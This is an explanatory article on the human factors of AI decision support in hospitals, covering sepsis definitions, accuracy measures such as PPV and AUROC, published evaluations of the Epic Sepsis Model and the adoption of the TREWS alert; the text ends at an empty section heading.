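# Human factors of AI decision support in sepsis care, triage and hospital scheduling

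## Sepsis, triage, scheduling and the people who use the software

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. Older forms use simple rules, for example to warn that two drugs interact. Many newer ones are statistical models fitted to the records of past patients. Hospitals use them to warn of sepsis, rank patients by urgency and plan appointments and operations. In most of these uses, the software only produces a number or a message. A nurse, doctor or booking clerk has to notice it, judge how far to rely on it for that patient and find time to act on it.

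### Sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection, such as pneumonia, an infected wound or a urinary infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline, puts the annual toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths.

The usual formal definition of sepsis, from the 2016 international consensus Sepsis-3, is "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". This means that the body's own reaction does much of the damage. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, in its 2016 edition, gives the two Sepsis-3 criteria for bedside use as a documented or suspected infection and an acute rise of two or more points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. The score adds up points for how badly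 the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys are working. Septic shock is sepsis in which the circulation and the cells' metabolism fail badly enough to raise the risk of death substantially.

No single test confirms sepsis. The infection may only be suspected, and organs can malfunction for other reasons, such as heart failure or heavy bleeding. According to Prescott and colleagues, blood cultures, which grow bacteria from a blood sample, are positive in only 10–20% of patients with sepsis, and doctors identify an organism by any means in 60–70%. Cultures also tend to take a day or more, which is longer than treatment can wait. *Sepsis Definitions*, a review of the competing criteria, quotes the Sepsis-3 group's acknowledgement that no simple clinical criteria, scans or laboratory results yet "uniquely identify a septic patient".

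Doctors therefore work with degrees of suspicion. Prescott and colleagues sort patients into definite, probable, possible and unlikely sepsis, and the deadline for antibiotics depends on the category. According to the summary on the Society of Critical Care Medicine's web page, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), patients who may be in septic shock should get antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour, and so should patients with probable or definite sepsis without shock. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, doctors have up to three hours to look for another cause. If infection is unlikely, they should defer antibiotics and keep monitoring the patient.

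Sepsis needs fast treatment because an untreated infection keeps spreading, and organs that get too little blood and oxygen for hours may not recover. Earlier antibiotics are associated with fewer deaths, most consistently in septic shock, but the evidence is weaker than the firm deadlines suggest. Prescott and colleagues rate its certainty as very low, mainly because most of it comes from observational studies, in which patients who got antibiotics early may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

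Giving antibiotics to everyone with suspected sepsis would do harm, because the drugs have side effects, disturb the body's normal bacteria and breed resistance. Some 10–30% of the patients whom doctors first treat for sepsis turn out to have a noninfectious or nonbacterial condition. A warning tool involves the same trade-off. If its developers set it to react to fainter signs, it will catch some patients sooner, but it will also lead doctors to order blood tests and drugs for more people without sepsis.

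### Triage and scheduling

Triage means ranking patients by how long they can safely wait. When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse usually has a few minutes to assign an urgency level based on a short account of the complaint and the patient's vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level). Many triage scales have five levels. Ambulance call handlers make a similar choice by telephone, without seeing the patient. Under-triage means assigning a lower urgency than the patient's condition warrants, which can leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room. Over-triage means assigning a higher urgency than warranted, which harms patients further back in the queue.

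Scheduling staff decide who gets which appointment, how many minutes of operating theatre time to reserve for each procedure, and the order of the day's operations. Much of this depends on guesses about whether a patient will turn up or how long a given surgeon will take. If a clinic double-books a slot because it expects an absence and both patients arrive, one of them has to wait. An operation that overruns can delay the last patient's operation to another date. These errors seldom cause emergencies, but if the software's predictions are consistently wrong in the same way, they will repeatedly affect the same patients.

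### The work system

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the discipline of studying how people interact with tools, tasks, colleagues and surroundings, and designing work to fit people. Its practitioners prefer redesigning work to telling people to behave differently. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from CIEHF, the discipline's professional body in the UK, applies this approach to clinical software.

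The field's standard map of a hospital is SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety. In the diagram in NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference and work system explorer* (2022), a work system on the left influences processes, meaning the work that people do, and these in turn shape outcomes on the right. *A SEIPS-Based Analysis to Understand Safety Culture During Postpartum Hemorrhage*, a 2025 application of the model to severe bleeding after birth, divides the work system into six elements:

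- the team, with its skills and limits
- the tasks
- the tools and technologies
- the physical environment, including layout, noise and light
- the organisation, with its formal and informal rules
- the external environment of law, standards and payment

*Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics* points out that the model's outcomes include workers' safety and the quality of their working life alongside patient safety.

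This map shows that a sepsis alert affects only a small part of the work. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reports the obstacles that doctors, nurses and ambulance crews describe. A good prediction might help with one of them, vague early signs. The others include gaps in staff knowledge, interruptions, too few nurses, ambulances without thermometers, slow laboratory results and nurses not being allowed to start treatment until a doctor has written the order. Waiting for that order can use up all the time an early alert gains.

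### Four stages that a tool can take over

The word "automated" is too imprecise for software of this kind. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all.

CIEHF uses an emergency call as an example. Without software support, the call handler asks about symptoms, weighs them, selects a priority and records it for the dispatcher. In a half-automated design, software transcribes the call (acquisition) and flags a possible cardiac arrest (analysis). It then suggests a priority, which the handler can reject (decision). If the handler approves the priority, the software records it for the dispatcher (action). In the most automated design, a chatbot questions the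 caller and the software dispatches the ambulance.

Most sepsis tools cover the first two stages. They turn vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record into a risk score, and the staff decide and act. A triage tool that proposes an urgency level also covers part of the third stage. Scheduling software can carry out all four and book a slot without human review. Even the first stage depends on people, because the model cannot use a blood pressure that a nurse has measured but not yet entered.

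Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. They proposed judging a design primarily by how it affects users' mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Their secondary criteria are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

### The ironies of automation

The worry about complacency and decaying skills goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks. It describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for any of them.

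When operators have to take over from the automation, the plant is usually behaving strangely, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day, but skill fades without practice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also develops only through use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated systems of the time relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would not have the same skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly has no chance to do this.

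The operator's other task is to monitor the automation, which Bainbridge thought was nearly impossible. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to detect problems, but it is unclear who will notice when the alarm system fails. The operator also has no good way to tell whether a given decision is right, because the plant's owners installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator can. Bainbridge concluded that if people are to check the computer's decisions in detail, it must make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even where that is less efficient. The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

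How much of this applies to hospitals is debatable. Bainbridge's operators had handed control to a machine, whereas a doctor who receives a sepsis alert still examines the patient and prescribes, and so stays in practice. The point about alarms seems to apply much better. A sepsis tool is an alarm system for an uncommon event, and if ward staff come to wait for its alerts, nobody is well placed to notice the patient it misses. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a sepsis model that stops receiving laboratory results might keep producing low, plausible scores.

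### Trust, awareness and workload

Automation bias is giving a machine's output too much weight. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss what the machine did not flag. For example, a doctor might start antibiotics because of an alert although the patient's fast pulse comes from a failing heart, or a nurse might think no more about a newly confused patient because no alert has appeared. CIEHF warns against naming automation bias as the cause of an accident, since it is an easy conclusion to reach in hindsight, and advises looking at how the person and the software interacted.

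Staff can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct output. Designers want staff to have calibrated trust, which means relying on the tool more when it is more reliable in the case at hand. A doctor with calibrated trust might rely on a sepsis score when the laboratory results are fresh, but discount it on the day after major surgery, when the pulse and white cell count are often high even without sepsis. This is hard to learn because an average accuracy figure is little help with an individual patient, and because no test settles who had sepsis, so the doctor may never find out whether the alert was right.

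Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a nurse with good situation awareness sees a patient's pulse climbing, recognises a possible infection and expects the blood pressure to drop within hours. Workload is how demanding an activity is for a particular person. Opening, answering and documenting ten alerts in a night may be routine for an experienced nurse but overwhelming for a new one. Software that reduces workload by sparing people from going through the raw data can also reduce their situation awareness, because they may see only a recommendation and understand less about the patient.

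### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients, or of alerts, that are true cases. Staff experience PPV directly because it determines how often going to the bedside in response to an alert is worthwhile.

PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 true cases and 95 of the 950 others, so 40 of 135 flagged patients have sepsis, a PPV of about 30%. Move the same tool to wards where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis and it flags 8 true cases and 99 others. The PPV is now about 7%, although sensitivity and specificity have not changed. In general, where prevalence is the share of all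 patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Most tools compute a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the chosen threshold. A model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alerts, because their number depends on the threshold and on how rare the condition is.

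All four measures depend on someone's judgment about which patients truly had sepsis. One research team may apply the Sepsis-3 criteria to the records while another uses the doctors' final diagnosis, and the same tool can score better or worse depending on that choice. Timing also matters, because an evaluation that counts every flag on a septic patient as a success gives full credit for an alert that appears after the doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

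## The Epic Sepsis Model and the burden of false alarms

The Epic Sepsis Model is a warning tool included in the electronic health record software of Epic Systems, a US company. Every 15 or 20 minutes it uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Doctors or nurses see an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic released the first version, a logistic regression, in 2018. It adds up weighted items such as age, laboratory results and medication, and converts the total into a risk of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

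Within a few years hundreds of US hospitals were using the model. Convenience probably explains much of this, since 56% of US hospitals and health systems already ran Epic's software, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Treatment guidelines also strongly recommend that hospitals screen inpatients for sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

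### What Michigan found in 2021

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the flagged hospitalisations, 843 (12%) involved sepsis, so about seven in eight flags were false. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

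Most of the correct flags were also of little use. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team (specialist staff who go to deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital) that wants to flag more potential cases. It said attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold, with fewer false positives. Epic also cited the 183 patients in the model's favour, because staff might otherwise have missed them.

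A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have added to the 1,709 missed cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Michigan's own operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6 for live alerts, from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

The gap in AUROC comes mainly from a disagreement about when sepsis begins. Epic's developers identified cases from billing records and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and did not credit alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition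 and timing of sepsis. Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, so a model fitted to what clinicians noticed, when they noticed it, gives them little new information.

### Alerts about patients whom doctors already suspect

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture, antibiotics and a lactate test (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen). The orders go into the record. The first version of the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so the score rises and an alert appears at 12:15. At one o'clock, new laboratory results show that the patient's organs are failing, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before one o'clock will record a successful early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and the alert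 resulted from the doctor's own orders.

Statisticians call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data used for the prediction. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They scored the first version three times and moved the cut-off earlier each time:

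| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sepsis-related order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The last cut-off matters a good deal in practice because in 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Of the individual orders, blood cultures made the largest difference, with an AUROC of 0.53 when only scores from before the culture order were used. Doctors tend to order cultures when their suspicion is already strong.

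Leakage explains only part of the drop. The record also holds less data early in a stay, so any model will do worse then. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough estimate, more than half of the Epic model's fall comes from the difficulty of early prediction and the rest from its dependence on orders.

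Two emergency departments in Houston saw a similar pattern with live alerts. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 encounters from 2023, when the first version interrupted doctors and nurses with a pop-up as they opened a flagged patient's chart. The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts on septic patients came after sepsis had begun. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours, Epic's recommended time window. The PPV over the whole hospital stay was 31%, but that figure includes patients whose sepsis the alert did not anticipate.

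### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can refit it to data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first, according to Epic figures quoted by Wong and colleagues.

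Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had refitted the model and put it into use. By the Sepsis-3 criteria, 7,401 of these encounters (3.3%) involved sepsis. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which kept running in the background on the same patients. To compare the four systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases:

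| Health system | Sepsis prevalence | AUROC | Threshold | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The first version's PPV at the same sensitivity was 7% to 14%. The new model is clearly better, and it seems to depend less on what doctors have already done. When Wong and colleagues limited the analysis to scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Where the model was right, it was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

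A second evaluation had more mixed results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. For sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, excluding scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC, but excluding those from after the first lactate order cut it from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may therefore still depend partly on clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, and its inputs still include medication. However, the lactate restriction may also have changed the mix of patients, because another accuracy measure, which rises when cases are more common, went up.

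Neither test could count septic patients whom nobody suspected of having an infection. When researchers apply the Sepsis-3 criteria to records, they treat an infection as suspected only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert would be most useful for the patients nobody suspected, but the evaluations cannot show whether the model finds them.

The 60% sensitivity also somewhat overstates the model's performance. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. When they are included, the model gave a usable early warning for about 42% of cases.

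Results also vary between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a nine-hospital study in which the first version performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. The second version's AUROC was likewise lower at Michigan and Oregon, where the data came only from large referral hospitals, than at Emory and MetroHealth.

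This variation makes scores hard for users to interpret. Singh says in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that a score on the first version was the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Scores on the second version are not probabilities. Under the settings in the table, a score of 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at the other three systems, so a doctor who changes hospitals has to relearn what the number means.

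TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a pooled analysis in which researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the model. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. This objection is reasonable because the search for studies ended in August 2025, before the main evaluations of the second version.

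### Why most alarms are still false

PPV depends on the prevalence of sepsis, p, as well as on the model's sensitivity and specificity:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

With Michigan's figures for the second version (sensitivity 60%, specificity 83%, prevalence 4.1%):

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 13%

In 10,000 encounters, 410 patients have sepsis and the tool flags 246 of them, along with about 1,630 others. With MetroHealth's figures (60%, 96%, 1.8%):

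PPV = (0.60 × 0.018) / (0.60 × 0.018 + 0.04 × 0.982) = 0.0108 / 0.0501 ≈ 22%

At a specificity of 96%, 10,000 encounters at MetroHealth produce 108 true flags and about 390 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 22%. The published figure is 20%. Rounding explains the difference, because a specificity of 95.7% rounds to 96% but gives a predictive value of 20%.

Dividing false flags by true ones gives a version of the formula that is easier to think with:

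False flags per true flag = ((1 − specificity) / sensitivity) × ((1 − p) / p)

The left-hand factor describes the model at its current threshold, and the right-hand factor is the number of patients without sepsis for each patient with it. That number is about 23 at Michigan and about 55 at MetroHealth. MetroHealth's model wrongly flags 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. But MetroHealth has more than twice as many of these patients per sepsis case, so the number of false flags per true one falls only from 6.6 at Michigan to 3.6 at MetroHealth.

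The AUROC does not include the right-hand factor, so it can be high while most alarms are false. MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than Oregon (0.92 against 0.85) but a lower PPV (20% against 26%), because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Dutta and colleagues found the same reversal within a single group of patients by changing only the definition of sepsis. Under the definition that Medicare uses for quality reporting, 1.2% of encounters involved sepsis, the AUROC was 0.94 and the PPV was 7%. Under Sepsis-3, the figures were 2.9%, 0.89 and 11%. In each case the researchers used a threshold that balanced sensitivity against specificity.

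Michigan's experience is perhaps the most discouraging example. The counts in the 2021 study give the first version a specificity of 83% and a sensitivity of 33%. The second version had the same specificity and a sensitivity of 60%, but the PPV rose only from 12% to 13%. The two studies defined sepsis differently, and prevalence fell from 6.6% in the first to 4.1% in the second, mostly because the second excluded patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count. At the first study's prevalence, the second version's PPV would have been about 20%.

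At a sensitivity of 60%, specificity would have to reach 97.4% at Michigan and 98.9% at MetroHealth for half of the flags to be true. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that suggested a PPV of 60% as a reasonable compromise between missed cases and alert fatigue, and none of these hospitals is near that figure.

### Moving the threshold

A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but it will then miss more cases and detect others later. Figures from Mass General Brigham allow an estimate of this trade-off. With the threshold set to catch 60% of its 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases, the PPV was 20%, which works out at about 3,500 true flags and 14,000 false ones. Lowering the threshold to 9 raised sensitivity to 82% but cut the PPV to 11%, or roughly 4,800 true flags and 37,300 false ones. Each additional case detected therefore came with about 18 additional false flags, compared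 with four per case at the higher threshold. Dutta and colleagues report that the PPV never rose above 50%, even at high thresholds that few patients reached.

Epic has argued both sides of this trade-off. In 2021 it said that Michigan's threshold was too low and produced unnecessary false positives. Two years later, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*), it responded to another critical study by saying that the researchers had set the threshold several points higher than most customers do, which made the alerts late. Both statements are correct, but no threshold answers both complaints. Choosing one means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each case caught, and the acceptable number depends on who checks them. A dedicated nurse who reviews charts all day can work through a list on which one patient in nine has sepsis. The same alerts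 would be much harder for a doctor to tolerate as pop-ups during other work.

### Counting patients and counting predictions

The PPVs reported so far for the second version all count each patient once. But a patient who stays several days gets hundreds of scores and can set off many alerts. In the 2021 Michigan study, staff would have had to evaluate 8 patients to find one with sepsis if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they had responded to every alert, they would have had to evaluate 109 to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, Healthcare Innovation reports.

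*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both ways of counting to the same 31,951 hospitalisations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where the second version was running silently at a threshold of 25. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of these hospitalisations.

The patient-level count used one score per hospitalisation. This was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts per true one. The prediction-level count used one score for every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each was the highest score of the past two hours, and was checked against whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the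 PPV 4%, or about 24 false alerts per true one.

A patient's score might pass 25 on Monday, fall back, and pass it again on Thursday, a few hours before sepsis sets in. The patient-level count ignores Monday's score and records one success. The prediction-level count also records a false alarm on Monday, as would the nurse who came to the bedside that day. Tuttle and colleagues add that the patient-level AUROC mixes two time spans, because it measures sensitivity over an eight-hour window and specificity over the entire stay. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

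The figure of 0.62 is low compared with other prediction-level results for the second version. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues 0.84 within eight. Tufts had not refitted the model to its own patients, which probably lowered the figure. The method may also have lowered it. An average of hour-by-hour AUROCs compares only patients who have been in hospital equally long, so the figure isn't raised by the fact that high scores and new sepsis cases both cluster soon after arrival.

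The right count for a hospital depends on what the alert is for. If an alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the patient-level figure is close to what staff will experience, which in the four-system study was 4 to 8 patients evaluated per sepsis case. If each alert calls someone to the bedside because sepsis may be hours away, the relevant figure from that study is 21 to 35 alerts per case of sepsis within the next 12 hours.

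### Muting repeated alerts

After an alert fires, many hospitals mute further alerts on that patient for several hours. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it substantially reduced the number of alerts, although the PPV stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule lowered the average AUROC at Tufts from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance.

They attribute the drop to false alerts that patients who later develop sepsis often set off early in their stay. For example, a patient might set off an alert at 8 a.m. A nurse checks and finds nothing alarming, and the system then stays silent until 4 p.m., so no alert appears if the patient deteriorates at 1 p.m. In the Tufts data, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, which is also when alerts were most frequent, so a fixed mute is likely to cover the hours when sepsis begins. The result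 comes from a secondary analysis of a model that the hospitals had not refitted, so the size of the drop may differ elsewhere, but the mechanism would apply to any tool with a fixed mute.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a design for bedside monitoring software, handles repeats differently. The first score above the threshold opens an episode and triggers an alert. Later high scores in the same episode trigger another alert only if the risk climbs well above the level that opened it. The episode closes once the score has stayed below the threshold for a sustained period. In the example above, the one o'clock deterioration would trigger a new alert if the score rose far enough. According to the paper, the resulting drop in alerts should not be presented as an improvement in the model, since the predictions are the same.

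### How much alert fatigue has anyone measured?

Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff must deal with. Alert fatigue is the reduced attention they pay to alerts after receiving many that were false or unhelpful. Studies of the Epic model report much more about burden than about fatigue, and often infer fatigue from burden without comment. The 2021 Michigan study described a large burden of alert fatigue because the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations. Ostermayer and colleagues inferred fatigue in Houston from the timing of alerts. At Tufts, clinicians saw no alerts, so the ratio of 24 false alerts to each true one can only suggest what might happen if they did. These inferences are plausible, but none of the studies observed whether anyone had stopped paying attention.

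The first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic provide somewhat more direct evidence. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) supports the nurses' complaints about volume. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients across the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The researchers did not measure how many of the alerts were correct. Many may have been, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, but even accurate alerts are a burden when no one on the ward is free to answer them.

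According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*, the Epic model fired more than 140,000 times across Yale's hospitals in the first ten months of 2023, or about 460 times a day, and staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. AgileMD promotes a competing tool, eCART, and presents the figure in a comparison that favours eCART. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, gives the same percentage for an unnamed health system and interprets it as a sign of alert fatigue and workflow burden as much as of a weak model. It contrasts the Epic model with TREWS, a sepsis alert that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, and cites a trial of TREWS that found fewer sepsis deaths and more timely antibiotics.

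A low acknowledgement rate doesn't establish alert fatigue, because staff may leave alerts unanswered for other reasons. Some may have read an alert and gone to see the patient without clicking the button. Others may have already been treating the patient, or have seen the same alert an hour earlier. To establish fatigue, a hospital would need to show that the response rate falls as staff receive more false alerts, or recovers when they receive fewer.

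In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026), many of the junior doctors surveyed at an academic health system described the existing sepsis alerts as disruptive and unhelpful. This is good evidence that the alerts annoy doctors, but it doesn't show whether annoyed doctors respond more slowly to correct alerts, which would affect patients.

### Effects on care

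A tool with many false alarms can still help if its true alarms lead to earlier treatment, but there is little evidence on whether the Epic model does this. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting better outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of in-hospital death from sepsis were 44% lower after an alert based on the first version was introduced. They doubt the size of the effect because the study identified patients through billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will also find milder cases. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the first version that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. The four-system evaluation of the second version was not designed to measure outcomes.

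*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers an unnamed vendor's model in two emergency departments, where only about one visit in 300 involved sepsis. The model performed worse than its vendor had reported. Its alert went to nurses and prompted the staff to call a sepsis huddle, a short meeting about the patient. After the alert was introduced, the average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance, and the first dose of intravenous fluid came about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths among septic children fell from 6% to 4%, which could be due to chance. This was again a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the departments may have contributed. If the alert did help, the huddle was probably part of the reason, since it gave the staff a fixed way to sort true alarms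 from false ones.

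## TREWS: how clinicians came to use a sepsis alert

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert used at five hospitals, the first of which switched it on in 2017. Clinicians responded to 89% of its alerts. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports that they usually respond to only 6–45% of decision-support alerts, unless a hospital employs dedicated staff to review them. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in 2022 with a companion study of deaths, and an interview study of 20 users appeared the same year.

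### From the flag to the order

TREWS calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from laboratory results, vital signs, clinical notes and medical history. Unlike the first Epic model, it does not use antibiotics as an input, although a doctor's notes might still reveal a suspicion of sepsis. Before each hospital went live, the team set the threshold so that it would have caught 80% of that hospital's past cases.

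When TREWS flags a patient, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. The alert doesn't open a pop-up window or set off a pager, so a doctor can finish another task first. A nurse can look at the alert before the doctor does and pass it on if the patient shows signs of a new or worsening infection or an altered mental state.

Clicking the icon opens a page in the patient's record that shows the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, the sepsis treatments so far, and the measurements that went into the model. Stars mark the most important measurements. The software finds them by replacing a value with the population average and recalculating the risk (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*). For example, a high lactate gets a star if substituting an average one would cut the risk sharply.

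A doctor or other clinician with prescribing authority can then use the page to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. The software doesn't require a response. A clinician who confirms sepsis can order treatment in another part of the page. Nurses can see that part but can't place orders there.

Much of this differs from the alert one of the hospitals had used before, a rule-based pop-up that kept returning for the same patient. One physician recalled that it prompted for another lactate test every time the chart was opened, even after the physician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

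Developers and local clinicians also explained the tool to staff and recruited colleagues to promote it. They ran it first without showing alerts to clinicians, then with a small group of users, before switching it on everywhere. Afterwards the team attended staff meetings and tracked alerts and responses through weekly emails. Nobody tested the flag, the page and the training separately, so how much each contributed to the high response is unknown.

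### How often clinicians answered and agreed

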